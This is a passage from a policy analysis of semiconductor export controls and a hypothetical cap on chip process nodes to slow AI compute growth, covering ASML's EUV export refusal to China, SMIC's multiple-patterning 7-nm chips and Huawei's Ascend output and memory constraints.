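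The approval procedure is the useful part of the precedent for a node cap. Taiwan's government reviews an overseas fab before TSMC builds it and knows which process the company intends to run there. It could use the same power to refuse TSMC permission to run A14 in Arizona. It would need a new power to cap nodes in Taiwan, because the overseas rule doesn't limit what TSMC makes in Hsinchu or Kaohsiung.

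The purposes of the two policies conflict, however. N-1 and N-2 preserve Taiwan's lead by moving with the frontier, while a fixed cap would let everyone else catch up. If governments froze the industry at N2, fabs in Arizona, Texas and Hokkaido could reach the most advanced permitted node within a few years, and Taiwan would have to choose between abandoning its rule and keeping TSMC's foreign fabs behind those of its competitors.

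### What each government would give up

Taiwan would lose the most. The immediate loss of income would be small, since 92 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue still comes from nodes older than N2. Profit margins might even rise for a while, because TSMC would avoid the cost of launching new nodes. It expected the rapid expansion of N2 to take 3 to 4 percentage points off its gross margin in the second half of 2026. But a long freeze would weaken TSMC's ability to charge high prices for chips that nobody else can offer. It would also reduce the world's dependence on those chips, which many Taiwanese believe helps to deter a Chinese attack. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* reports that TSMC is spending $60 billion to $64 billion on new capacity and equipment in 2026. TSMC is making much of that investment because it expects customers to keep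 moving to newer nodes.

South Korea's position is more mixed. Samsung trails TSMC in contract chipmaking, and a freeze at 2 nm would give it time to raise its yields without TSMC drawing further ahead. It would have to give up the 1.4-nm node it plans for 2029, but its two Texas fabs could go ahead because both are for 2 nm. Memory matters far more to the country than contract chipmaking, since Samsung and SK Hynix dominate the kind that AI processors need. South Korea might benefit from a cap on logic chips alone, but a cap that also covered memory would freeze its most profitable industry, and its government would presumably resist as hard as Taiwan's.

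The United States would lose less in manufacturing than in the products that depend on it. Nvidia, Apple and AMD design chips for the newest processes and would have to compete without them. Washington also has money in the fabs. It took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel in 2025, and Intel's hopes of winning outside customers rest largely on 14A, which a freeze at 2 nm would forbid. It has also approved up to $4.745 billion in direct support for Samsung in Texas (서, *삼성전자, 美 테일러 2공장 내달 착공…1.5배 키워 '2나노 승부'*), where Samsung plans a laboratory for processes several generations ahead of current production. That laboratory would have no purpose while a production cap lasted.

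American officials would probably object most to the effect on China. The export controls are meant to keep Chinese chipmakers behind, and a freeze would give them a fixed target to catch up to. To support a freeze, the US government would have to value slower AI progress more than its lead over China, which it has not done so far.

### How much computing power would still grow under a cap

Under a perfectly enforced cap at N2, the world's stock of AI computing power would still grow through extra wafers and better chip designs.

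ASML's delivery plans allow a rough estimate of the growth in wafers. If chipmakers start 2027 with about 350 EUV scanners and receive 85 that year and 110 the next, their stock grows by about 25 percent a year. The estimate assumes that the number of leading-edge wafers for AI grows at the same rate.

Comparing Nvidia's H100 of 2022 with its B200 of 2024 helps isolate the gain from design, because TSMC makes both on closely related versions of its 5-nm technology. By Nvidia's specifications, the H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The B200 performs about 2,250 trillion, but it consists of two pieces of silicon, each about the size of the H100. That is 1,125 trillion per piece, a gain of 14 percent in two years, or about 7 percent a year. Computing per watt rose by about 60 percent over the same two years.

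Together, the two rates make each year's output of computing power about 34 percent larger than the last ($1.25 \times 1.07 \approx 1.34$). The total after five years also depends on how many chips exist at the start. If the stock has recently grown tenfold every two years, as Barnett and colleagues expected in the paper on halting AI, it equals about 1.46 times the latest year's output. Taking that output as 1:

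$$\frac{1.46 + 1.34 + 1.34^2 + 1.34^3 + 1.34^4 + 1.34^5}{1.46} \approx 10$$

After five years at a frozen node, the world would have about ten times as much AI computing power as at the start. This assumes no chips wear out, but even if every chip from before the freeze had failed by then, the world would still have about nine times as much.

If all new AI chips instead moved to A14 in the third year, each wafer would provide about 1.35 times as much computing, because it would hold nearly 20 percent more circuitry and that circuitry would run about 12 percent faster. The table compares this case with the capped one at different rates of growth in the number of wafers, to show the effect of the cap itself. Both cases include the 7 percent gain from design.

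| Growth in wafers per year | Growth in total computing power after five years, capped at N2 | With A14 from the third year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2× | 6.1× |
| 25% | 9.9× | 12.2× |
| 50% | 18.5× | 23.6× |

At each rate, the cap lowers the final total by only 15 to 22 percent. Holding wafer output constant has a much larger effect, cutting the capped total from about ten times to five. The total still grows because a fab that makes the same number of chips every year keeps adding to the stock.

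Two of the assumptions make the cap look more effective. The calculation assumes that AI chips use N2 from the start, although most made in 2025 used versions of 5 nm. Moving to N2 in the first year would nearly double the logic on each wafer ($1.6 \times 1.2 \approx 1.9$), and the total after five years would be up to eighteen times the starting stock instead of ten. The comparison also counts only 16-bit arithmetic, but AI developers have been switching to shorter numbers, which let the same silicon do more operations. They can't shorten them much further, because the B200 already supports 4-bit numbers.

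The cap could matter more if electricity is limited, because A14's power saving of 25 to 30 percent would let a data centre with a fixed power supply do 33 to 43 percent more computing. A longer cap would also block more than one node. If the node after A14 brought a similar improvement, the industry would lose two 1.35-fold gains, and wafers from the frozen fabs would provide about 55 percent of the computing they otherwise could ($1/1.35^2 \approx 0.55$).

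## The refusal to sell EUV scanners to China

The Dutch refusal to let ASML sell EUV scanners to China began with an order from the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. SMIC ordered one machine in April 2018 for about $150 million, according to Silicon UK's *US ‘Pressured’ Netherlands To Block China Chip Equipment Sale*, and the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to export it.

*Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* (Alper, Sterling and Nellis, 2020), a Reuters investigation that relies mostly on unnamed officials, describes how the Americans tried to stop the sale. They first looked for a way to block it themselves and didn't find one. They then held at least four rounds of talks with the Dutch, including meetings between defence officials in Washington in late 2018 and January 2019. In June 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo visited the Netherlands and urged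 Prime Minister Mark Rutte to stop the sale.

ASML's licence expired unused on 30 June. On 18 July Rutte visited the White House, where officials gave him a classified intelligence report on what might follow if China acquired the technology. The Dutch government normally considers a renewal within eight weeks, but that period ended in late August without a new licence. In January 2020 ASML was still waiting for an answer to a new application.

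Later reports often describe this history imprecisely. Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands* (2024) credits "U.S. rules imposed in 2019", but according to Alper and colleagues, Washington had no rule that applied. *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, describes EUV machines as never permitted for export to China, but the Dutch permitted the export of one and then let the permission expire.

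### Who could stop the sale

The rules start with the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 countries that keeps a common list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The United States, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea are members, while China and Taiwan are not. Members change the list only by consensus, and each decides for itself whether to license a particular sale.

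The list covers any scanner whose light has a wavelength shorter than 193 nm, which includes every EUV machine. It also covers scanners that can print features of 45 nm or less, but it calculates that size with a fixed $k_1$ of 0.35. For the best immersion scanner this gives:

$$0.35 \times 193 / 1.35 \approx 50 \text{ nm}$$

So the Wassenaar list left out immersion scanners, even though ASML's could print 38-nm features in practice. When governments later wanted to restrict these scanners, they had to write new rules outside Wassenaar. They could hardly have changed the list after 2022, because Russia is a member and can veto additions.

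The European Union copies the list into its own law, so ASML needs permission from the Dutch government to send a listed machine outside the EU. For exports to a few close partners, such as the United States, ASML can use a standing general licence. Taiwan isn't one of those partners, so the Dutch could in principle refuse to license a scanner for TSMC under the same law they applied to SMIC.

The United States had a weaker legal claim over the sale. Its export law applies to a foreign product if American components make up a large enough share of its value, which for most goods going to China was 25 percent. The Commerce Department audited ASML's EUV machine and found that the American share was below that, according to a source who spoke to Alper and colleagues. The US government had no legal way to block only the Chinese order. It could probably have stopped ASML's San Diego plant from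 exporting light sources, but that would have cut off Intel, Samsung and TSMC as well as SMIC.

The foreign direct product rule offers another route. It applies, whatever the value of the American parts, if American technology helped to make the product or the main equipment of the plant that produced it. The exporter then needs an American licence for the destinations or customers that the rule names, wherever the product was made. In 2020 Washington extended the rule to chips for Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, and TSMC stopped supplying them. A company that ignores the rule risks fines and the loss of its American suppliers, which ASML could not do without.

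| Legal instrument | Who controls it | What it could do about SMIC's order in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar list | 42 countries, by consensus | Made EUV scanners subject to licensing, but could not refuse a sale |
| Dutch export licence | The Netherlands | Stop the sale without anyone's consent |
| Limit on American content | The United States | Nothing, because the machine was under 25 percent |
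| Foreign direct product rule | The United States | Nothing as the rule then stood; a wider version could have blocked the sale |

In 2019, the Netherlands could stop the sale alone, but the United States needed Dutch consent. The United States has since expanded its export-control powers, but using them against an ally has serious drawbacks. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told Bloomberg in June 2026 that controls must come about "on a voluntary basis".

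### The extension to immersion scanners

The refusal in 2019 left SMIC free to buy ASML's immersion scanners, which Chinese chipmakers later used to make 7-nm chips. In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed with the United States to restrict exports of the more advanced immersion scanners. Japan had to take part this time because a Dutch refusal alone would have sent some of ASML's customers to Nikon.

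| In force from | Government | ASML models covered |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | The Netherlands | NXT:2000i and later immersion models, including the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i |
| November 2023 | The United States | NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, if bound for advanced Chinese fabs |
| September 2024 | The Netherlands | NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i |

The first Dutch rule covered immersion scanners with an overlay of 1.5 nm or better. ASML's NXT:1980i, at about 1.6 nm, fell just outside the rule, although a fab willing to work more slowly can also use it for multiple patterning. The American rule of November 2023 closed that gap by lowering the limit on American content for such machines from 25 percent to zero, so a single American part was enough to bring a Dutch scanner under American law.

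The American rule exempted machines that the exporting country controlled itself. When the Dutch added the two older models to their own list in September 2024, ASML had to apply to The Hague instead of Washington for those licences. By adopting the American restriction, the Dutch regained the right to decide each case.

ASML held licences to keep shipping its newer models until the end of 2023. Shortly before they ran out, the Dutch government partly revoked a licence covering the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes this as part of several years of tightening under American pressure. By April 2024, Fortune reported, the United States also wanted the Dutch to stop companies from servicing machines that Chinese customers had bought before the controls took full effect. More than two years later, ASML was still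 servicing many of them. The MATCH Act would force it to stop.

The restrictions came late and still left Chinese chipmakers with many machines they could buy. They bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), and probably have more than 300 running. China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 36 percent in the last quarter of 2025 to 19 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Techzine's *U.S. concerned about possible ASML EUV leak to China* attributes the fall to stricter controls, but one quarter is weak evidence because a few large orders can change the figure substantially. Techzine also reports that the US government was pressing the Dutch government not to renew existing DUV licences, so the Dutch must still have been granting some.

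### The claim that a machine reached China

For seven years, nobody publicly showed that the refusal to sell EUV scanners to China had failed. Then, on 19 June 2026, Bloomberg reported that the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told ASML's managers in a series of meetings, including one in April, that he was concerned one of the company's EUV machines might be in China.

Senior American officials, speaking anonymously, accused ASML of bad faith. They claimed to have evidence that the company had shipped China specialised transport equipment and other parts related to EUV, according to TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026). They would not show the evidence, citing its sensitivity, and did not claim to have proof of a working machine. People briefed on the allegation described it to The Economist as "unverified" yet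 "not unfounded" (*Has China obtained the world's most important machine?*).

ASML denied all of it. In a statement quoted by Shah, Dey and Peverieri, in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*, the company said that it had never shipped China an EUV machine, or any part specially designed for one. It also circulated a document in Washington that accounts for 340 machines, 314 in use and 26 decommissioned, with none in China. Its reasons for thinking a secret transfer impossible are practical:

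- An EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes and is roughly the size of a school bus.
- Customers can't move one without ASML's help, because it needs special handling.
- ASML monitors the machines online and would notice if one lost its connection or behaved abnormally.
- The machines need constant maintenance, and ASML's own engineers handle the parts it ships to customers' fabs.

These are good reasons to doubt that a complete scanner is printing chips in China. Someone would have had to take it from one of a handful of customers, any of which would notice the loss, and then run it without ASML's help. It is harder to rule out that parts got through, because online monitoring presumably doesn't cover decommissioned machines or spare parts, and ASML can vouch only for what it shipped itself. Some experts told The Economist that components might have reached China through ASML's suppliers or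 other third parties. Others suspected that the dispute was about DUV tools and parts, most of which ASML is legally allowed to sell.

Both sides also had interests at stake. Congress was debating the MATCH Act, which ASML and the Dutch government opposed, and an EUV leak would have helped the bill's supporters. Some European officials suspected Washington of trying to push ASML to move more of its business to America. According to Gore-Langton, American officials had voiced similar suspicions before without producing evidence. Liu (2026), in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*, reports that the rumour was ridiculed, and treats China's lack of EUV and shrinking access to DUV as the real limits on its chipmakers.

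Sjoerdsma said on 2 July that the Dutch government was not investigating the claim, and by the end of November nobody appeared to have published evidence for it. Based on public information, the refusal has kept complete machines out of China, but it is unknown whether it has kept out parts. That may be enough for denial, because one smuggled scanner among more than 300 would add almost nothing to the world's output of chips. China would benefit mainly by taking the scanner apart and copying it. In 2018 an American court found that a competitor founded by former ASML employees had stolen the company's secrets. Export licences do little to stop engineers from changing jobs, and former ASML engineers reportedly helped to build China's own EUV prototype.

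China can also get some chips made with EUV scanners without owning a scanner. The Trump administration has agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips, which TSMC makes using EUV, to China. The Economist notes that this weakens the American case for asking the Dutch to give up sales of older machines.

### Why the refusal was cheap

The refusal has outlasted two changes of president in Washington and several Dutch governments. Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025) reports that Dick Schoof, then the Dutch prime minister, said in January 2025 that the Biden administration had "pushed very hard" and that he expected the same from Trump. He described the Netherlands and the United States as aligned on China. The refusal's duration is the best available evidence that governments can agree on an EUV restriction and keep it for longer than the five years a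 short node cap might last.

Those who agreed to the refusal lost little by it. SMIC had ordered one EUV scanner, and ASML sold 26 in 2019. ASML expected its Chinese sales to rise in 2020 with or without the export licence, because it could still ship older machines. When the controls later widened, ASML said they wouldn't materially hurt its results, since demand elsewhere made up for lost Chinese orders. TSMC, Samsung and Intel kept buying EUV scanners and moving to new nodes throughout, and their governments gained a lead over China.

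A freeze enforced by withholding scanners would eliminate that other demand. One analyst expects TSMC to receive 38 machines in 2027, which would bring ASML about $10 billion at the recent average price of $270 million. That is nearly 70 times the value of the order the Dutch gave up in 2019, and it excludes sales to Samsung, Intel and the memory makers. A freeze that capped nodes and still allowed new scanners would spare ASML most of this loss, but TSMC and its customers would lose the next node.

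The politics of a freeze would also differ. In 2019 Washington pressed Mark Rutte's Dutch government to help restrain a Chinese chipmaker. In a freeze, Washington would have to restrain Intel and Nvidia, and no government could press it as hard as it pressed Rutte. Europeans already resent American pressure over controls aimed at China. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said on 30 November 2026 that allies must agree on controls and not have them imposed, according to dpa-AFX's *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026).

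The Dutch government could also stop the sale without passing a law or announcing a ban. ASML could not ship without a licence, so the government only had to let the old one expire and not renew it. To stop A14 in Hsinchu, Taiwan's government would first have to create a similar licensing requirement, then refuse TSMC a licence for as long as the freeze lasted.

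## Chinese 7-nanometre and 5-nanometre chips made without EUV

SMIC never received the EUV scanner it ordered in 2018, but by 2022 it was selling 7-nm chips made on ASML's immersion scanners, using a technique that TSMC and Intel had also used before EUV was ready. Analysts still disagree about whether those chips show that refusing to sell EUV scanners failed.

### How a fab prints finer lines than its scanner can

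One immersion exposure can print lines with a half-pitch of about 39 nm, or a full pitch of 78 nm. A fab that needs finer lines can print coarse ones and use them as scaffolding, a method called self-aligned double patterning:

1. The scanner prints lines at a 78-nm pitch, and an etch tool copies them into a temporary layer and trims them to about 19 nm wide.
2. A deposition tool coats the tops and sides of the lines with a film about 19 nm thick.
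3. An etch tool that cuts straight down removes the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it standing on the sides of each line.
4. The fab removes the original lines. Each one leaves behind two thin walls, one from either side.
5. An etch tool uses the walls as a mask to cut the pattern into the layer below.

There are now twice as many lines in the same space. If the fab treats the walls as a new set of lines and repeats steps 2 to 4, it gets four lines for every one the scanner printed:

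$$39 \;\rightarrow\; 19.5 \;\rightarrow\; 9.75 \text{ nm half-pitch}$$

The doubling itself needs more deposition and etching but no more exposures. The extra exposures come afterwards, because this method makes only long parallel lines, and a circuit also needs breaks in those lines and connections to the layers above and below. One immersion exposure can't print breaks that close together, so the fab spreads them over several masks, each with its own exposure.

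Each of those exposures can land slightly off target. Suppose each lands within 1.5 nm of the pattern before it, the limit in the first Dutch rule on immersion scanners. Random errors grow with the square root of the number of rounds, so after four rounds the last pattern could be 3 nm out of place relative to the starting pattern ($1.5 \times \sqrt{4}$). If all four errors were in the same direction, it could be 6 nm out. The gaps between SMIC's finest wires are about 10 nm wide, so a misplaced connection can easily come too close to the neighbouring wire.

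### What the extra steps cost

As an illustration, suppose that each extra step spoils 1 percent of the chips and that a process without EUV needs twenty extra steps:

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$$

The fab keeps about 82 percent of its original yield, so a yield of 80 percent would fall to about 65 percent. If each step spoiled 2 percent, the yield would fall to about 53 percent. Small improvements in each step therefore raise the overall yield substantially, which is one reason to expect SMIC's yields to rise with practice.

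Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) estimate in *The Lithography Loophole* that a modern 7-nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps. Without EUV, a fab has to double or quadruple the dozen or so most critical steps. They conclude that Chinese fabs use one and a half to two times as many hours of immersion scanning per wafer as TSMC. They also cite estimates that SMIC's 5-nm process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20 percent.

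The 40 to 50 percent makes more sense as the extra cost of a wafer than of a working chip. If TSMC's yield were 80 percent and SMIC's 20, a working chip would cost SMIC four times as much even if the wafers cost the same. If SMIC's wafers were also 45 percent more expensive, it would cost about six times as much ($1.45 \times 4 = 5.8$).

A yield figure also means little without the chip's size, because a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. If half of 400-mm² chips work, then at the same defect density about 78 percent of 140-mm² phone chips would work, but only 32 percent of 665-mm² AI chips. Huawei's 2025 AI processor, the Ascend 910C, joined two pieces of silicon (dies) of about 665 mm² each, while the Ascend 950 of 2026 uses two of about 400 mm². Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing and AI, thinks Huawei shrank the dies to improve yield.

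Multiple patterning also takes time. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend processor, compared with about three months for similar nodes at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware. SMIC's engineers may wait more than half a year to see how a change to an early step affects the finished product, so yields probably improve more slowly too.

### What laboratories found inside Huawei's phones

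SMIC doesn't publish a roadmap for its advanced processes, so outsiders learn about them by buying a phone, cutting up the chip and measuring it. Huawei's 2023 phone chip, the Kirin 9000S, used SMIC's 7-nm process, called N+2. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* reports that N+2 is supposedly a close copy of TSMC's N7.

When Huawei released the Kirin 9030 in late 2025, commentators guessed that it might be a 5-nm chip. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identifies the process as N+3, a denser version of SMIC's 7-nm technology, and finds it "significantly less scaled" than TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nm processes. China had put TechInsights on its list of "unreliable entities" that October (Particle.news, *TechInsights Ties Huawei’s Kirin 9030 to SMIC’s N+3 Process*), but the company was still able to obtain a phone containing the chip.

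Ahmad and Wagner (2026), from a rival laboratory, reached a similar conclusion with more measurements in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* They compared the Kirin 9030 with a cheap phone chip made on N6, TSMC's improved 7-nm process, by measuring thin slices of both under an electron microscope. The Kirin's fins are about 32 nm apart, in an arrangement consistent with quadruple patterning of lines printed 128 nm apart. Its finest wires have a pitch of 32.5 nm and alternate slightly in width, another sign of quadrupling. The finest wires on the N6 chip are about 40 nm apart and need only doubling.

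By one measurement, SMIC's N+3 process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre and TSMC's N6 fits 108 million. Some of SMIC's density comes from placing the electrical contact for each gate directly over the transistor, where N6 places it to one side.

SMIC's finest wires are closer together than the 36 nm in Intel's current 18A laptop chips, but the comparison is misleading because Intel moved the power wiring to the back of the wafer and so doesn't need to pack the front as tightly. Finished products are a better comparison. Huawei's Kirin 9030 performs about as well as the best Android phone chips of three years earlier. Apple's low-power core does 20 percent more integer work than Huawei's fastest core and draws 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for Huawei's. Part of that gap comes from Apple's better designs rather than the manufacturing process.

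So neither laboratory has found a Chinese chip with the density of TSMC's 5-nm process. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* has since reconstructed the full set of masks for N+3, layer by layer. Anyone enforcing a node cap could use this kind of analysis to identify the process behind any chip on open sale without entering the fab, though it would miss chips that never leave their owner's data centre.

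### Enough scanners for more wafers than SMIC makes

Estimates of China's stock of DUV machines are vague, with one giving more than 300 and another "several hundred". Purchases can be estimated more precisely. ASML shipped 129 immersion scanners worldwide in 2024, and Fedasiuk and Torres calculate that China got about 90 of them, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. At those prices, the roughly $13 billion that Chinese chipmakers spent on DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026 would have bought at most about 230 immersion scanners, and fewer if they also bought simpler machines.

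The 90 scanners from 2024 alone could process about 2.2 million advanced wafers a year if they ran nonstop. At 275 wafers an hour, each scanner would make 2.4 million exposures a year, and a wafer needs roughly 100 exposures if a dozen of its 80 lithography steps take two or four exposures each. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. At the 2026 rate, SMIC would process 720,000 wafers a year, which 60 scanners could expose running half the time.

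Fabs also need many of these immersion scanners for older chips, and SMIC needs other tools too. But a shortage of scanners is clearly not keeping China's output of AI chips low at present.

### How many AI chips Huawei makes

Patel and colleagues and Epoch AI both estimate about 800,000 Ascend processors for 2025. That total is limited evidence of how many dies SMIC made, because Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. By Patel and colleagues' counts, all the Ascend processors of 2024 and 2025 contained roughly two million dies. TSMC's dies could have supplied nearly all of these, even after some losses in packaging.

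The forecasts for 2026 look wildly different:

| Source | Ascend output in 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 250,000–300,000 processors | Only what Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory would support |
| Huawei's reported plan | About 600,000 of the 910C, and up to 1.6 million dies in all | The whole Ascend line |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 1.5 million processors | Every source of memory, including slower kinds |

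Bloomberg reported Huawei's plan from unnamed sources, and IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relayed it. Some of the disagreement comes from the difference between counting dies and counting processors. Each 910C or 950 contains two dies, so 1.6 million dies would make only about 800,000 processors. Epoch AI's forecast implies nearly twice as many dies as Huawei's plan.

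The rest is mostly about memory. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Epoch AI expects Chinese-made HBM to support only about 240,000 processors in 2026, close to the earlier forecast. It adds 430,000 with foreign memory that was stockpiled or smuggled in during 2025, 80,000 with newly smuggled HBM, and 750,000 of a version without HBM. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for the leading language models. Huawei built the version without HBM for the stage when a model reads the user's input, which needs the most arithmetic and the least memory traffic of any stage in running the model.

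All 1.5 million would equal about 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors on paper. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s in the same year, so Huawei's total would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the top of the range. Huawei's software is also less mature, so the gap in actual use is probably wider.

### Memory is the tighter limit for now

A rough calculation supports the view that SMIC isn't what limits Huawei's output. A wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 mm². Epoch AI's forecast includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s, which need 2.14 million working dies. If only 20 percent of the dies worked, Huawei would need about 76,000 wafers, or roughly a tenth of SMIC's advanced capacity for the year.

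High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is much scarcer. The United States announced controls on HBM in December 2024, and Samsung shipped China seven million stacks in the month before the controls took full effect. Patel and colleagues estimate that China bought 13 million stacks in total, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

China's largest maker of ordinary memory, CXMT, is growing fast but has barely started on HBM. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reports that no Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume and that CXMT's latest version of it is reportedly still in risk production. If so, even Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 processors may be too high. By September 2026 the shortage had raised the prices of Chinese AI chips by 20 to 50 percent in two months, according to the Russian news site CNews, citing Reuters. Huawei was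 asking more than 250,000 yuan, about $37,000, for the version of the 950 with HBM. Epoch AI had assumed a price of about $20,000 for the Huawei chip, and at that price Nvidia's B300 offered 3.4 times as much computing per dollar. If the Huawei chip costs $37,000, the B300 offers more than six times as much.

The lack of EUV explains little of this shortage. CXMT claims a half-pitch of 11.95 nm for its newest ordinary memory, which it makes by quadruple patterning, close to that method's limit of about 10 nm. TechInsights measured 14.8 nm on the previous generation but hasn't yet checked the new one. The greater difficulties with HBM are drilling connections through the chips, stacking them and getting a good yield. The United States separately restricts some of the equipment for this work.

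Lithography should matter more as the memory supply improves. Epoch AI compares Nvidia with a Huawei that relied only on Chinese HBM. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing from each gigabyte, for a total computing gap of nearly 200 times. In 2028 it would have only 11 times as much memory but get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte, for a gap of about 100 times. Nvidia's chips do more partly because their transistors are denser, but also because Nvidia puts more silicon into each processor, which TSMC's better yields make affordable.

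### Two readings of the same record

Fedasiuk and Torres treat immersion scanners as a loophole that could undermine the export controls as a whole. SMIC makes 7-nm chips without EUV and is developing a 5-nm process. It and Huawei accept costs that would deter TSMC or Samsung, and the machines they need are already in China. Fedasiuk and Torres want governments to control scanners by what they can print and to refuse sales to all of China by default. Ahmad and Wagner also find that the controls raised SMIC's costs without stopping its progress. They add that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to another Chinese chipmaker, Hua Hong, on government orders, so restrictions on one named company will soon accomplish less.

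The case that denial worked rests on quantity. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, and Huawei's total computing output to remain a small fraction of Nvidia's. Huawei's Eric Xu conceded in October 2026 that the company can't make enough chips even for Chinese customers, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. Fedasiuk and Torres accept much of this. They put China's production at 1 to 2 percent of the American-led industry's capacity, but worry about its future production.

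Much of the disagreement over whether the controls worked is therefore about their aim. They failed in 2022 if the aim was to keep China at 14 nm, but the dates suggest they have succeeded if it was to keep China behind. TSMC started volume production of N7 in 2018 and N6 in 2020, and SMIC was shipping comparable chips four to five years later each time. TSMC also reached 5 nm in 2020, but Epoch AI expects Huawei's first AI chip at roughly that density, the Ascend 970, only in late 2028. SMIC is still advancing, but its lag would then have grown to eight years.

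The volume figures are weaker evidence than they appear that denying China EUV works. Today's low output is due more to the controls on memory than to the lack of EUV. Patel and colleagues think that Huawei could have made over five million 910Cs in 2026 from the available logic dies if not for those controls and the memory shortage. That would have provided a large amount of computing power without an EUV scanner in China.

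### How far the method could go

SMIC could in theory make finer lines with the scanners it has. It now prints lines about 128 nm apart and quadruples them to reach a pitch of 32 nm, but its scanners can print lines 78 nm apart, which would give a pitch of 19.5 nm. The practical limits are the cuts in the lines, the connections to them and the accumulated errors. Ahmad and Wagner sketch two further processes that SMIC might manage with immersion scanners. The table compares them with N3P, the process for Nvidia's next processors, using Epoch AI's figure for N3P's density.

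| Process | Status | Gate pitch | Height of a standard circuit cell | Million transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+3 | In production | 57 nm | 228 nm | 113 |
| SMIC N+4 | Hypothetical | 54 nm | 198 nm | 138, about the same as TSMC's N5 |
| SMIC N+5 | Hypothetical | 53 nm | 170 nm | 164 |
| TSMC N3P | In production | Not given | Not given | 224 |

N+4 would need quadruple patterning on at least one more layer of wiring. N+5 would also need power connections on the back of the wafer, which require extra bonding and thinning. Each change is plausible alone, but Ahmad and Wagner expect the difficulties to add up. Even N+5 would be only about 19 percent denser than TSMC's N5 of 2020, and much less dense than N3P. A determined chipmaker could probably use immersion scanners to get somewhat below 5 nm, but not to reach a true 3-nm process at a price many customers would pay.

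Huawei's LogicFolding technique stacks circuits by splitting a block of logic between two or more dies and bonding them face to face. Huawei says this will give it the density of a 1.4-nm process by 2031, or about 295 million transistors per square millimetre. That figure counts the transistors in every layer, whereas TSMC and Intel usually count only one layer. By Huawei's method, an AMD processor due in 2026 would reach 460 million. Stacking still gets more transistors from an old process, and a limit on the density of a single layer wouldn't restrict it.

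### A worldwide cap that relied only on EUV

If governments took all EUV scanners out of use to hold every chipmaker at 7 nm, SMIC's record suggests that some would get past the cap within a few years. TSMC made its first 7-nm chips on immersion scanners, and it would have better inspection tools than SMIC and full service from ASML. A cap somewhere between 5 nm and 3 nm would be more likely to hold, though chipmakers could get around it by stacking chips.

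The rest of the world would not share China's shortages. Samsung, SK Hynix and the American company Micron would still sell HBM to Nvidia, although losing EUV would make their newest memory harder to produce. The extra patterning would still raise costs, but AI companies could easily pay them. At $30,000 a wafer and 40 working dies, the silicon in a two-die processor costs $1,500. If wafers cost 50 percent more, that would add $750 to a product that sells for about $40,000. If the yield also fell to a quarter of its previous level, the silicon would cost $9,000. Nvidia could absorb or pass on even that, whereas makers of cheap phones would be priced out long before then. But Nvidia would need four times as many wafers to make the same number of processors. The slowdown would therefore come from a shortage of fabs, and it would ease as chipmakers built more of them.

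A cap at N2 is less vulnerable to immersion scanners. Even SMIC's hypothetical N+5 would be far less dense than N2, so for many years nobody could use uncontrolled machines to surpass the permitted node in ordinary single-layer chips. The more relevant workaround is to apply SMIC's method to EUV. A standard EUV scanner prints a half-pitch of about 13 nm, and one round of pattern doubling would reduce that to 6.5 nm, finer than the 8 nm of a single High-NA exposure. The cuts and connections would again be the hard part. But if governments withheld only High-NA machines, TSMC could work on them with a large fleet of EUV scanners that ASML still maintained, far more than SMIC has had.

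## The MATCH Act dispute and Chinese retaliation

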